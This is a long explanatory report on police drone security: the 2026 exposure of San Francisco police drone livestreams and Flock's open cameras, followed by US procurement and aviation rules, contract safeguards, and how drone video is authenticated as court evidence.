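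By early 2026, the San Francisco Police Department's (SFPD) drones were making about 700 flights a month, or 23 a day. Not all were responses to crimes. *A look at SFPD's new drone program* (Melendez and Myers, 2026) reports 274 training flights in January.

These totals cover the whole fleet, which had grown to 98 drones, but the link showed only five. Those five made 20 flights in the two days the researchers watched. At that rate, the link would have exposed about 1,800 flights over the six months. Two days is a short sample and the drones may have flown less in winter, so the true number could be much lower. Even so, the researchers probably recorded only a small fraction of what a stranger could have seen.

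### What each side said

The police told reporters the link was only for law enforcement and that outsiders had "improperly obtained" it. They said they had disabled it immediately, tightened their rules on sharing and found no sign that anyone but the researchers had watched. The matter was still under investigation in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SFPD drone livestreams exposed operations online for months, investigation shows* (2026).

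Curry and Robert said they had not bypassed any security. The link's settings support their account, since it required no password or PIN. The police may well have intended the link only for officers, but the software did not restrict access to them.

The department's statement that it knew of no other viewers is also weak evidence that there were none. Skydio's controller could show a pilot how many people were watching a flight, but Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, later acknowledged that customers could not see who was viewing a link. Web servers often record each visitor's internet address, so Skydio may have records that could help show whether anyone else watched. Neither the police statement nor Bry's mentions a search of such records.

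Skydio at first put the responsibility on its customers. It told ABC7 that police agencies decide which drones a link shows, how long it lasts and whether it needs a PIN, and that they have to find "the right balance between security and accessibility". Skydio had also warned them in its instructions to keep links short-lived.

About a week after WIRED's report, Bry took a different position in *No data breach but plenty we can do better*, writing that Skydio had not been hacked but that its product had made it "much too easy" to create a long-lasting, unprotected link. He apologised to the police and the city, thanked the researchers for raising the problem, and said the company was already working to make links more secure and give customers more control over who watched.

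Bry's account is more convincing than the company's other one. Someone at the department chose the settings, but Skydio built a system that let one employee make that choice for a whole year without anyone else's approval, and others were unlikely to notice.

### What Skydio changed

Within six weeks, Skydio had delivered part of what Bry promised. Skydio (2026) listed no change to sharing links among the highlights of a software update that began on 16 July, only three days after WIRED's report, but the next update, on 20 August, addressed them.

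Skydio now looks for sharing links that have been active for more than three days without a PIN. Administrators get a weekly email with each link's name, age and creator, and every user of the cloud software sees a banner they can dismiss. A settings page shows which links are active and whether each has a PIN. In the same update, Skydio (2026) introduced an audit log of important activity and settings changes. Administrators can search the log by person and date, and it keeps entries for 90 days.

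The new alert would have caught San Francisco's link. Even if one weekly email had gone out just before the link passed the three-day mark, an administrator would have received the next one within about ten days. However, someone still has to read the email and act on it. A year-long link with a PIN triggers no alert, even if dozens of people have the PIN.

Skydio's notes on the August update don't mention a compulsory PIN or login, a maximum life for links, or a record of who watched. Bry had said that unprotected links were too easy to create and that customers couldn't see who was using them. The update helps administrators find unprotected links after someone has created them, but it does not appear to let customers see who is using them.

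### What would have stopped the leak

Requiring a login would have been the surest protection, because anyone who found the address in a public archive would have reached a login page instead of live video. Since early 2025 Skydio's cloud software has let staff sign in with their department's existing accounts, so officers would not have needed a new password. Logins are harder to arrange for a neighbouring force or a fire chief who needs the video at once, but a one-time code sent to a known phone number could work in most of those cases.

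A short time limit would have worked almost as well. Bry wrote that ReadyLinks usually expire after 24 hours, and a link made in December with that setting would have expired months before June. But whoever created the link could choose a later date. A department needs a maximum link duration that ordinary users can't exceed unless an administrator approves it.

A PIN would probably have kept Curry and Robert out, unless someone had published it with the address. But a PIN is much weaker than a login. Everyone who receives it can pass it on, and a four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so the software must block repeated guesses. When Skydio introduced PINs in January 2025, it warned that they do "not provide full security protections". Links that a pilot creates on the X10's handheld controller could not have a PIN, according to the instructions available in July 2026.

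Viewer logs can reveal an intruder and show how far a leak has spread, though they don't keep anyone out. They are most useful when each viewer has to log in, because the log then contains names instead of internet addresses. The software could also alert an administrator when someone watches from an unfamiliar place.

Regular reviews would have limited the damage without new technology. If someone had checked the list of open links once a month, the department could have closed this one by January. An administrator can revoke a link immediately, even during a flight. The San Francisco Council on Information Technology's *Unmanned Aircraft System Policy* (2019), which the city amended in the same month that the researchers found the link, is meant to ensure that departments share drone data securely. A general aim like this does little unless a named person is assigned to look for open links.

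Encryption would not have helped, because the service delivers watchable video to anyone who opens the link. Buying American equipment, which US politicians often recommend as protection against Chinese surveillance, would not have helped either, because Skydio is based in California.

The best combination is a login for routine viewing and a strict time limit on the few links that must work without a login. Alerts and reviews can then catch mistakes. The San Francisco Public Defender's *Letter Opposing DGO 10.12* (2026), a response to the police's draft drone order, cites the leak and asks for a further safeguard, a complete record of every transfer of video to another agency.

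### Flock's exposed cameras

Six months before the San Francisco story, the technology news site 404 Media reported a more serious failure at Flock Safety, which also supplies police drones. At least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras were open to the internet without a login. Condors are fixed to poles or traffic signals, but they can turn and zoom to follow people. Journalist Jason Koebler stood under one in Bakersfield, California, and watched himself live on his phone while colleagues hundreds of miles away watched the same feed (quoted in SFist, 2026).

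San Francisco's link only let outsiders watch, but on Flock's Condor cameras they could also reach the control pages, where they could download about a month of stored video, change settings and read the camera's logs. An intruder could have interfered with what a camera recorded as well as spied through it. Flock said it had fixed the problem, which it called a limited mistake in the set-up of a small number of devices.

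The two leaks need different defences. San Francisco's police had created their link on purpose and could have found it in their list of links. A customer would have had little reason to suspect that a Condor's control page was public, because nobody had shared it. The supplier therefore has to search the internet for its exposed devices, as outside researchers do, and tell customers what it finds. The Condor exposure did not involve Flock's drones and doesn't show that they have the same fault.

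Stored video can leak in much larger amounts than a live feed, because an unsecured archive exposes everything the police have kept, not just what the cameras film while a link is open. In 2021 an anonymous source published 1.8 terabytes of police helicopter footage and said it came from an unsecured cloud server, according to the Dallas Observer. Dallas police confirmed that some of the video was theirs. Much of it was dated 2019, the ABA Journal reported.

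### Misuse by people with accounts

A login requirement can't prevent misuse by people who are authorized to log in. In 2017 a British court sentenced Adrian Pogmore, an officer who had worked in South Yorkshire Police's air support unit, to a year in prison for using the police helicopter to film people sunbathing naked and a couple having sex. Reports on the San Francisco leak don't describe any officer using a drone for private purposes.

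Viewer logs would have done little to expose Pogmore, since operating the camera was his job. To catch such a case, a supervisor has to compare the video with the call that was supposed to justify the flight, which is difficult when records are vague. The ACLU's analyst found a San Francisco flight that the police had categorised as a criminal investigation, although its stated purpose was to check on someone's well-being. Bultman (2026), in *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns*, later found other vague entries, and some missing ones, in the city's flight data.

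A department can also give accounts to the wrong people. The Public Defender's letter repeats an allegation by the EFF and the ACLU of Northern California that San Francisco's police let agencies in Georgia, Texas and other states search the city's licence-plate database directly. Several of the searches reportedly referred to federal immigration enforcement. The allegation concerns plate readers, but a department that shares drone video through a cloud service could make the same mistake. Requiring a login would not block these users, because they have valid accounts, and a viewer log would show them as authorised. The department has to decide which agencies should have access and regularly check how they use it.

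### The FBI's security policy

American police already have to follow strict security rules for some of their data. The FBI's *CJIS Security Policy* sets minimum standards for agencies and contractors that handle information from the databases of its Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) division. Each user needs an individual account and must log in with at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a code. Agencies must encrypt the information when they send it outside a secure site, and keep audit records for at least a year. Staff who can see the information unencrypted need fingerprint-based background checks. An agency that breaks the rules can lose access to the databases.

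These rules probably don't apply to most live drone video, though a sharing link with no login would plainly break them if they did. The policy protects "criminal justice information", which essentially means data that the FBI's division supplies, such as fingerprints, criminal histories and records of wanted people. Police drone video of a street comes from the department's own camera rather than from the FBI.

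The answer can change when the police combine the video with other information. If an operator's screen shows a wanted person's FBI record beside the drone video, and the department shares the whole screen, the policy covers the record. None of the accounts of the San Francisco leak mentions FBI records among the exposed data.

The policy therefore protects information based on where it came from rather than how much harm its release could do. A live view into someone's flat during a police visit may be at least as sensitive as an old arrest record, but only the arrest record is likely to fall under the FBI's policy. States can impose stricter rules, and a department can treat all its drone video as if the policy covered it.

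Besides buying a service that meets the FBI's standards, a department that made this choice would need to turn off links that work without a login, even if the supplier offers them. It would also need to copy Skydio's audit log at least every 90 days, because the company deletes entries long before the FBI's one-year minimum.

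## What purchasing rules and contracts require

American rules on police drone purchases mainly concern a drone's country of origin. Congress has limited which drones federal money can buy, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has blocked most new foreign models from sale, and Florida has made its police stop flying some drones they already owned. None of these rules would have required a password on San Francisco's video link. Such protection depends on the department's contract, and may soon also depend on a federal aviation rule.

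### Federal money

The American Security Drone Act, which became law on 22 December 2023, covers drones from companies on a government list. The list includes firms based in China or under its government's influence, their subsidiaries, and others that US officials consider a security risk. Of these companies, DJI matters most to police. It is a Chinese firm that dominates the world market for small drones.

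The Act immediately stopped federal agencies from buying these drones. Since 22 December 2025, it has also stopped them from flying the drones and limited how state and local governments can use federal grants. According to the text in Rupprecht Law's *American Security Drone Act of 2023*, nobody may use federal funds to buy a listed drone or "in connection with the operation" of one.

Local police may still buy and fly listed drones with non-federal money. A department that bought a DJI drone with city funds can keep it, though it probably can't use a federal grant to buy new batteries or train the pilot.

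The same limit applies to equitable sharing, a programme that gives local police part of the money and property seized in joint investigations with federal agencies. The Department of Justice's *Impact on Using Federal Equitable Sharing Funds for Certain Drones* (2025) tells departments not to spend this money on buying, operating or repairing a listed drone. Because the list can change, departments must check it before every purchase and should keep a record of the check.

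The bans expire on 22 December 2028 unless Congress renews them. The head of a federal agency can waive the grant ban in a particular case, but only with approval from the White House budget office and after notifying Congress.

These limits affect more departments now that more federal money is available. The DRONE Act, part of a recent defence law, opened two major grant programmes to police drone purchases, according to Nott's *Federal Funds Now Available for Police Drone Purchases*. Under a draft bill from June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Drone Manufacturing Dominance Act of 2026* (2026), police agencies applying for certain grants would have to certify to the Attorney General that they will not make certain purchases after 1 January 2027. Depending on its final wording, the bill could restrict purchases made with city money, which the 2023 Act does not restrict.

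### The FCC's list

The FCC approves radio equipment for sale in the United States, and almost every drone contains a radio. On 22 December 2025, the agency added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. New models on the list cannot get the approval they need for import or sale. The ban applies to drones from every foreign country, not only China.

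According to the FCC (2025), the decision did not affect drones people already owned, and shops could keep selling models the agency had already approved. A police department could therefore still buy an older DJI model with city money if a dealer had one in stock.

In January 2026 the FCC exempted drones and components on the Pentagon's Blue UAS list of vetted equipment, along with some products that meet the federal Buy American standard. Both exemptions end on 1 January 2027. Makers of other drones can apply for individual approval. *US agency removes Chinese toy drones from import ban list* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the FCC had allowed some new models by June, when it also exempted toy drones.

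In July 2026, the FCC proposed banning the import and sale of previously approved equipment from nine companies. sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026) explains that owners could keep using equipment they already had because the FCC would limit sales without cancelling the equipment's approval.

An August proposal would matter more to police because it would cover drones with thermal cameras, laser scanners, docking stations or other features that the FCC calls "military-grade". Police use thermal cameras to search for people at night, and most drone-as-first-responder (DFR) programmes depend on docks. DJI called the proposal a "total reversal", because the December decision had left approved models on sale. Popa (2026), in *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*, adds that a rule based on features could affect any manufacturer. The FCC took comments until 2 September. This proposal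 would not stop owners from flying their drones either.

Keeping an old drone in service may still become difficult. Spare parts could be hard to find, according to TV Technology's *FCC Removes More Drones from Covered List of Banned Products* (2026). Software is a more serious problem because FCC rules restrict changes to equipment on the Covered List, including its firmware. Without an exception, a ban meant to improve security could have prevented owners from fixing known flaws.

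The agency therefore suspended that restriction for drones it had already approved. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), issued in January, allows updates, including security fixes, until at least 1 January 2027. *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, gives 1 January 2029, so the FCC may have extended the waiver. A department with foreign drones should confirm the date, because a drone that can no longer receive security fixes becomes riskier as researchers find new flaws.

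### State bans and New York's older drones

Florida went further than the federal government by requiring its police to stop using drones from makers outside a state-approved list by January 2023, even drones they had bought with their own money. The state later set aside $25 million to help pay for replacements. Other states' bans have different terms, so a department has to check whether its state's law stops only new purchases or also sets a date for retiring the drones it has.

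New York City's police have kept some of their older DJI drones. The department's first fleet, in 2018, was 14 DJI drones. When it began sending drones to emergency calls in 2024, it chose the American-made Skydio X10. Federal rules did not require it to replace the DJI models. The rules restrict federal spending and the sale of new models, but a city can still fly drones it bought with its own money.

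A police department that keeps its older drones after buying American ones saves the cost of replacing working aircraft, but it has to install updates from two makers and secure two sets of apps and accounts. If it assumes the American drones have solved the security problem, it may give less attention to the older ones just as their parts and updates become harder to get.

### The case against DJI

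The FCC's fact sheet on the December listing gives two reasons for restricting foreign drones. National security agencies fear that someone could use them for attacks, unauthorised surveillance or the theft of sensitive data, and they think that reliance on them weakens the American drone industry. The second reason may be a good one for supporting domestic makers, but it does not help a police department judge whether a particular drone is secure.

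The security argument against DJI rests on the Chinese government's power over companies in China, which must by law assist state intelligence work. Officials could in principle order DJI to hand over customers' data or send an update that changes how its drones behave. A police drone can record the inside of homes and the positions of officers, so the harm could be serious even if such an order is unlikely.

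DJI says customers decide whether to share their data and can fly its drones without an internet connection. In June 2024 it removed the option for American customers to copy their flight records to its servers. It also asked the US government to inspect its products. In December 2024 Congress gave the security agencies a year to assess the company, and required the FCC to add DJI to its list automatically if they did not. No agency published a technical assessment of DJI's products before the deadline. The FCC instead acted on a finding about foreign drones in general.

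Independent tests support part of each side's case. In 2020 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton examined three DJI products for an American drone company and found no evidence that they sent users' data to DJI or to China. The same year, the French security company Synacktiv found that a DJI app for Android phones could install new software without going through Google's app store, and GRIMM, an American company, confirmed the finding. DJI said the feature was meant to replace altered copies of the app. Neither Synacktiv nor GRIMM showed that DJI had misused it.

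In 2023, German researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the CISPA research centre reported 16 security flaws in DJI drones, some of which could let an attacker crash a drone in flight. DJI fixed them after the researchers contacted the company. The team also showed that DJI's drones broadcast the pilot's position without encryption. This could reveal an officer's location during a siege, although US rules now require most drones to broadcast similar information.

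None of these studies found DJI passing police video to the Chinese government, but they cannot rule out a future order from Beijing to do so, because each tested only the software that existed at the time. Synacktiv's finding makes this concern more credible, since a maker that can install software outside the usual checks can change a product after a laboratory has approved it. Unlike testing, a ban on DJI removes that particular risk.

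The main objection to banning drones by country of origin is that people can still make mistakes when setting up a permitted drone or its software. The leaks from San Francisco's drones and Flock's Condor cameras both involved American suppliers.

The American Security Drone Act lets four federal departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, buy a listed drone if the purchase is in the national interest and they have modified the drone so that it can't exchange data with its maker and poses no other cybersecurity threat to national security. Local police have no such exemption when they spend federal grants. Extending it to them would make sense for a drone that flies only near its pilot and stores video on a memory card, but most departments would need outside help to show that the modification worked.

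The Act covers only drones. The FCC's December listing also covers certain communications and video surveillance equipment, but not foreign ground robots in general. Neither would stop a police force from buying one of Unitree's vulnerable robot dogs.

### Part 108

Part 108 is the Federal Aviation Administration's planned rule for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), which currently require a waiver. The agency published its proposal on 7 August 2025 and sent the final version to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

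The public therefore does not yet know how the final rule treats police. The proposal would require a permit for smaller, lower-risk operations and a certificate, with closer federal review, for larger or more complex ones. The permit group includes "civil interest deployments", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025). Many police flights would seem to fit that description, but a large city's fleet might not count as small. Departments also need to know whether they can keep using their existing waivers.

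Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to yield to a drone. The exceptions include flights near airports and over the most densely populated areas, so a police drone over a city centre would often still have to avoid the other aircraft. Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the agency's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

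The most important part for security is a set of duties for drone operators. Each operator would need a written policy for protecting its software, hardware and networks and for responding to attacks, and would have to review it at least once a year. Staff could have only the network access their jobs require, and former employees would lose theirs.

Operators would also have to report security incidents to the Federal Aviation Administration within 96 hours. This would cover loss of control over a drone and any unauthorised access to the operator's networks, devices or data, even if the access did not affect a flight. Each report would describe what happened, the weakness responsible and what the operator had done about it.

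San Francisco's police would have missed the 96-hour deadline for reporting their leak, because the clock would start at the incident, not its discovery, and the link had been open for six months before they learned about it. A department could also argue that nobody gained "unauthorised" access, because the link had no login to bypass. The final rule would work better if it started the clock at discovery and stated that accidental exposure counts. Even then, the report would go to the aviation regulator, and the people in the video might never hear of the leak.

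The proposal would require drone makers to protect their aircraft against deliberate electronic intrusion, including malware and tampering with a supplier's software. The duty would not cover jamming or physical attacks. Makers would also have to report any "hazard" in their models within 10 days. The proposal does not define the word, but lawyers at Crowell & Moring think the agency could reasonably apply it to security incidents. If it did, a maker could no longer leave a serious flaw unreported for months, as happened with Unitree's robots.

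Companies that provide flight planning, tracking and similar services would have their own security duties, including reporting unplanned outages as well as break-ins. These reports would be useful to police because a failure at one company could ground several departments' drones at once.

The proposal sets goals for operators and makers without listing the exact protections they must use. That lets them adopt better methods as attacks change, but it also lets a department with a sound written policy allow video links without a login. Crowell & Moring warns that the approach "leaves risky room for interpretation". A department that wants a particular protection will still have to ask its supplier for it.

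### What contracts say

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has published drone security requirements that a police department could adapt for a contract. OMB's *Ensuring Government Use of Secure Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) applies them to federal agencies' drones, wherever they were made, and to grants for drones that will handle federal information. A city's patrol drone may handle very little federal information, so many police grants could fall outside the requirements, but departments can still adopt them voluntarily.

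Under these requirements, an agency should be able to refuse any data transfer that the law does not require, and to choose where its data is stored and who receives it. Suppliers' standard contracts usually address the narrower question of who owns the recordings. Axon's standard agreement leaves ownership with the customer and makes the customer solely responsible for sharing and deleting its recordings. Versions of Flock's agreement that cities signed in recent years also left ownership with the customer, but gave Flock a lasting right to use anonymised data to improve its products, so a department can own its video and still have little control over what the supplier learns from it.

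Owning the material doesn't prevent the supplier's staff from opening it. Axon's agreement lets its employees open customers' material to troubleshoot, perform maintenance and enforce the agreement. Some access is necessary, since an engineer may need to see a damaged file to repair it. The budget office's list contains no specific rule for suppliers' employees. A department could require that it approve each instance of access and that each be recorded in an audit log the department can read.

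Remote commands need similar limits. A department buying a Spot should ask who can send Boston Dynamics' shutdown command and how the company protects it. The budget office recommends that agencies with sensitive data consider drones they can lock or erase remotely, ideally without the maker's help.

The budget office wants software updates to come only from the maker or a trusted company, through equipment separate from the agency's main network. Where altered data or commands could do moderate or serious harm, operators should also test an update before using it on a mission. Testing first is practical for firmware that an officer installs by hand, but much harder for cloud software, which the supplier can change for every customer overnight. A contract can require advance notice of such changes and a way to return to the previous version, with an exception for urgent security repairs.

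An update can also change what a drone does. Flock's agreement has allowed the company to make upgrades it considers necessary or useful, including ones that improve its competitive position. That wording is broad enough to cover a new autonomous function, such as following a car, that the city never discussed when it bought the system. The budget office's requirements do not address this. The simplest protection is a clause that keeps every new tracking, recognition or automatic-launch function off until the department agrees in writing. This gives the department time to update its public policy and train its pilots.

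The requirements set no deadline for a supplier to tell its customer about a breach. If Part 108 keeps its 96-hour limit, police will need to hear from the supplier well before then. A contract could require the supplier to give a first warning within 24 hours of discovering a breach, then provide the access records that show whose video was exposed. Without those records, a promise of notice would have done little to help San Francisco's police.

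Security testing is another gap. The federal list asks operators in higher-risk cases to check that an update file is intact, but it does not require an outside specialist to attack the drone, its app and its cloud service before purchase. A department can make that test a condition of the sale, ask to see the results, and set a deadline for the supplier to fix serious flaws. Small departments have little bargaining power, so they would do better to buy jointly or copy the terms a larger city has obtained.

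### Donated equipment

A gift can let a police department acquire technology without many of these negotiations. In 2025 San Francisco accepted a donation worth $9.4 million for its police real-time investigation centre, which also runs drones. Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, backed the gift, and much of it came through a private charity, the San Francisco Police Community Foundation.

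When a city spends its own money, it normally invites competing bids and compares prices, and its elected officials weigh the purchase against other needs. With a gift, the donor and the police can choose a product before that comparison. Officials may also find it hard to refuse equipment that appears free, even though the city may later have to pay for subscriptions, repairs and staff.

Most of the federal rules don't cover donated drones either. The American Security Drone Act restricts the use of federal funds, and the budget office's security requirements apply to federal purchases and grants. Unless state law prohibited it, a foundation could legally give a police department an older DJI drone without anyone having to check its security first.

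Laws can require review of gifts too, however. California law requires a city's elected body to approve police drones and robots before the police accept them, even as donations. In 2023 the Los Angeles City Council voted eight to four to accept a Spot robot dog worth nearly $280,000 from the city's police foundation, and required the police to report on its use every three months.

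## How drone and robot recordings become evidence in court

Before a jury can see a drone's video, someone has to authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the prosecutor says it is. Police can do this most easily with a chain of custody, a record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. A knife in a sealed bag may need only a few signatures on a label, but a drone recording can pass through the aircraft, a mobile network and the servers of several companies, and more than one copy may exist by the time a lawyer asks for it.

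### From the camera to the courtroom

The chain of custody should begin when the machine starts recording. A drone or ground robot can log its serial number, firmware version and operator alongside the video, and a drone can add its telemetry. The log should also show when an autonomous function was running, because a lawyer may ask whether the pilot or the software pointed the camera. A live stream can lose frames when the signal is weak, so a copy stored on the aircraft may be more complete than the one officers watched.

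New York's police must publish an impact and use policy covering each surveillance technology and the rules for using it. According to NYPD's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), several of the department's drones stream video to officers' phones and command centres. The DJI Avata, a small drone for flying indoors, does not stream, so any recording has to be retrieved from the equipment after the flight.

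During upload, the receiving system should log when each file arrived, how large it was and how many files the flight should have produced. If a drone filmed with both colour and thermal cameras but only one file arrived, staff could look for the other while it may still be on the aircraft. Without that check, someone may reuse the memory card and erase the only copy.

The video may then move from one company's servers to another's. New York's drones send it to an authorised supplier's cloud, which shares it with other suppliers' systems for storage or viewing. A second system might convert the video to a new format, drop the telemetry, or replace the time of recording with the time of upload, so each company should log when it received the file and any changes it made. The department also needs its own copy of any log that a supplier deletes early, such as Skydio's 90-day audit log.

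When someone exports a recording for a case, the log should show who exported it, which part of the video they took, and what format and software they used. A short clip can mislead by leaving out what happened just before it. New York's staff can decrypt drone footage only through authorised vendor software, so a lawyer without that software may need a converted copy. Conversion is normal, but the police should keep the original and record how they made the copy.

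In New York the police give video related to a criminal case to the prosecutor, who passes it to the defendant under the state's discovery laws, the rules on sharing evidence before trial. A complete handover would include every camera view, the telemetry and the logs, with a list of the files. The main danger is that the police decide what is relevant before the defence sees any of the material.

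At trial, the pilot can testify that the video matches what appeared on the screen during the flight. The pilot saw the scene only through the drone's camera, but an officer who was on the ground can confirm the events independently. They may not know how the drone calculates its position, so a dispute over telemetry may require testimony from an engineer.

### Hashes and linked logs

A hash is a short number that software computes from a file. Anyone who runs the same method on an identical file gets the same number, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash using a modern method such as SHA-256. If the police record a video's hash when they receive the video, a defence expert can compute the hash again two years later and see whether the file has changed.

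The log needs protection too, since someone who secretly viewed or replaced a recording might delete the entry that reveals it. A linked log makes this harder by including the previous hash in each new one:

h(i) = H(h(i-1), record i)

Here H is the hashing method, record i is the latest entry, h(i-1) is the hash stored with the entry before it, and h(i) is the new hash. Suppose entry 1 records an upload, entry 2 records that an officer opened the file, and entry 3 records an export. If someone rewrites entry 2, its hash no longer matches the stored one. If they replace the stored hash, entry 3's hash no longer matches either, and the same happens with each later entry in the log.

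A person who controls the whole log could still rewrite entry 2 and recalculate every hash after it. The department can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to someone outside, such as a court or an independent auditor. Once an auditor holds the hash of entry 500, nobody can change the first 500 entries without creating a mismatch. Newer entries can still be rewritten until the department sends the next hash. A linked log also cannot show an event the system never recorded.

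A hash can prove only that a file has not changed since the hash was computed. For example, a drone might land at 14:00 and upload its video at 14:10, and the cloud service might compute a hash at 14:11. If someone edited the video at 14:05, the hash would match the edited version and every later check would succeed. Someone reading the log could then wrongly conclude that the video had never been altered.

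The drone can nearly close this gap by hashing every few seconds of video as it records. It should also sign the hashes with a secret key that stays inside the aircraft, because otherwise someone could replace both the video and its hash. A department whose drones can't do this can hash the files as soon as an officer removes the memory card, and record how much time has passed since landing.

Hashing on the aircraft still depends on the aircraft being secure. An attacker with root access might alter the picture before the software hashes it, or use the secret key to sign a false recording. If spoofed satellite signals gave the drone a false position, the drone would hash and sign that too. An expert may therefore also need the machine's security records, including its firmware version and any flaws known at the time.

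San Francisco's draft drone order contains no rule on hashes or access logs. A department can put such a rule in its technical procedures instead, but then a defendant has no public standard for judging a missing hash.

### When the clocks disagree

An unaltered recording can still give the wrong location for the drone. The video and the telemetry may use different clocks, and software that combines them has to match each frame to a position.

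New York's Skydio X10 can fly at up to 45 miles per hour, or about 20 metres a second. At that speed, a two-second difference between the video and telemetry clocks produces a position error of about 40 metres, which could put the drone over the next street or on the wrong side of a building. Some of the department's DJI drones can reach 51 miles per hour, which would raise the error to about 46 metres.

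A hovering drone would have no such error in its position, but it might be turning. If it turned at 30 degrees a second, a two-second clock error would make the camera's direction wrong by 60 degrees. An analyst who used that direction to mark a suspect's window on a map could choose the wrong building.

The same two seconds matter when lawyers compare the drone's video with a body camera, an emergency call or a gunshot detector. In a police shooting, the order of an officer's warning and a suspect's movement can decide whether the force was lawful. The drone usually records no sound, so an investigator may have to match its video to another device's audio.

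An examiner can measure the mismatch between the video and telemetry clocks by finding the same event in both records. If the drone leaves the ground at 14:02:10 in the video but starts to climb at 14:02:12 in the telemetry, the difference is two seconds. The examiner should repeat this near the end of the flight, because one clock may run slightly faster than the other. If the gap has grown to three seconds by landing, a single correction is not enough. The examiner should save the corrected version as a separate file so that the defence can check the original times.

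Examiners also need to know that their software reads a particular drone's records correctly. Since 2018, the US standards agency NIST has hosted copies of data from drones that the forensics company VTO Labs flew and then took apart. Examiners can run their software on this data and compare their results with those of other examiners. However, a firmware update can change the format of a drone's records, so a successful test on an older version may not be enough.

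### The federal rules

To pass the first test in a US federal court, the party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is what the party says it is. The opponent can still argue that the recording is misleading or inaccurate, and the jury decides how much weight to give it.

Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a machine's output with evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result" (Justia, *Rule 901*). For telemetry, a technician could explain how the drone calculates its position and describe tests of its accuracy.

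Two other rules can spare the technician from testifying in court. *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* explains that under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can sign a certificate that an electronic system produces accurate records. According to National Law Review's *New Rules Tackle Authentication Electronic Data*, the committee behind the rule gave the example of a phone's automatic record of the time, date and GPS position of each picture. A drone produces similar records, so the rule suits telemetry.

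Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, such as a copy of a drone's memory card. The certificate usually relies on matching hashes to show that the copy is identical to the source. If someone altered the video before the first hash, the hashes would still match, and an accurate certificate would not reveal the change.

Neither certificate proves that the information is correct. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, points out in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that an opponent can still object that certified computer output is unreliable. For example, even if a drone's flight record is admitted with a certificate, the defence could still argue that tall buildings had disrupted the satellite signal.

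The pilot's written report can be excluded as hearsay, which U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* defines as a person's out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. A pilot's note that "the suspect dropped a gun" fits this definition, while telemetry usually doesn't because no person made the statement. Courts can admit many public records despite the hearsay rule, but in a criminal case that exception does not cover what law enforcement officers observed. A prosecutor who wants to prove that the suspect dropped the gun will usually need the pilot's testimony or video that shows it.

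Louisiana passed a law in 2026 specifically for police drone footage. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Self-authentication; unmanned aircraft system footage*, a prosecutor can authenticate the footage with a certificate if the defence receives it at least 45 days before a criminal trial. The certificate gives the date and time of the recording and states that the copy is true and accurate. It can name the drone's operator, the custodian of the recording, or another police employee who knows the system.

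The footage is admissible without the operator's testimony unless the defence demands that testimony within 30 days. If it does, the prosecutor can't rely on the certificate, although the footage may still be admitted some other way. This procedure saves time when nobody disputes the video. But the 30 days help only if the defence already has enough information to spot a problem, and the certificate does not have to include a hash, an access log or a clock check. The law also counts the drone's metadata as footage, so a lawyer who accepts an ordinary-looking video may also be accepting disputed position data.

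Federal judges have considered a further rule for deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had dealt with a challenge involving deepfakes. Furman's committee cited the survey in May 2026 when it decided that a new rule was not yet necessary.

The committee has nevertheless drafted a rule, Rule 901(c), in case the problem grows. A party who called a video a deepfake would first have to present evidence that could support the claim. The other side would then have to prove that the video was more likely than not genuine, a higher standard than usual. Signed hashes from the aircraft would be strong evidence at the second stage. A department that kept no logs might have to rely on the pilot's memory, and the committee warns in its note that a witness's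 knowledge will not ordinarily be enough.

### How courts have treated disputed video

Recent rulings on security cameras show how much the result can depend on the court. New York's highest court took a strict view in February 2026 in *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)* (Wilson, 2026, writing for the majority), a child-abuse case that rested entirely on three videos. A hacker had taken them from a home security camera, keeping only clips from a longer feed. The FBI found them about two and a half years later, and the hacker never testified.

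An FBI agent told the court that he had noticed nothing to suggest tampering, but nobody asked whether he had checked for it or had the training to do so. A state investigator confirmed that the room in the videos matched the family's living room. The majority held that this testimony was not enough, partly because a fake can include details of a real place. It ruled that the lower court should not have admitted the videos, and dismissed the case. Judge Shirley Troutman dissented, objecting that nobody had mentioned deepfakes in the original hearing and that the majority was creating "new and perhaps insurmountable hurdles".

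In New York, a person who saw the events or who operated, installed or maintained the camera can authenticate a video. Other witnesses, expert or not, can establish that it accurately shows what was in front of the camera. A drone's pilot should be able to meet this standard easily. The prosecutor may have more trouble if the pilot has left the force, or if the drone flew a programmed route while the pilot was watching another screen. A technician who maintains the system could then testify, and the logs would become more important.

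Federal appeal courts have been more willing to accept imperfect recordings. HaystackID's *New Court Case Exemplifies Evidentiary Challenges with Deepfakes* describes an appeal by two people who said that a victim's aunt had deleted critical footage from a video compilation. A divided Eighth Circuit panel considered the circumstances as a whole and found that the video met the "low bar" for authentication. Casemine reports that in another murder case, the Fourth Circuit relied on circumstantial evidence to accept a phone recording of a laundromat's surveillance video.

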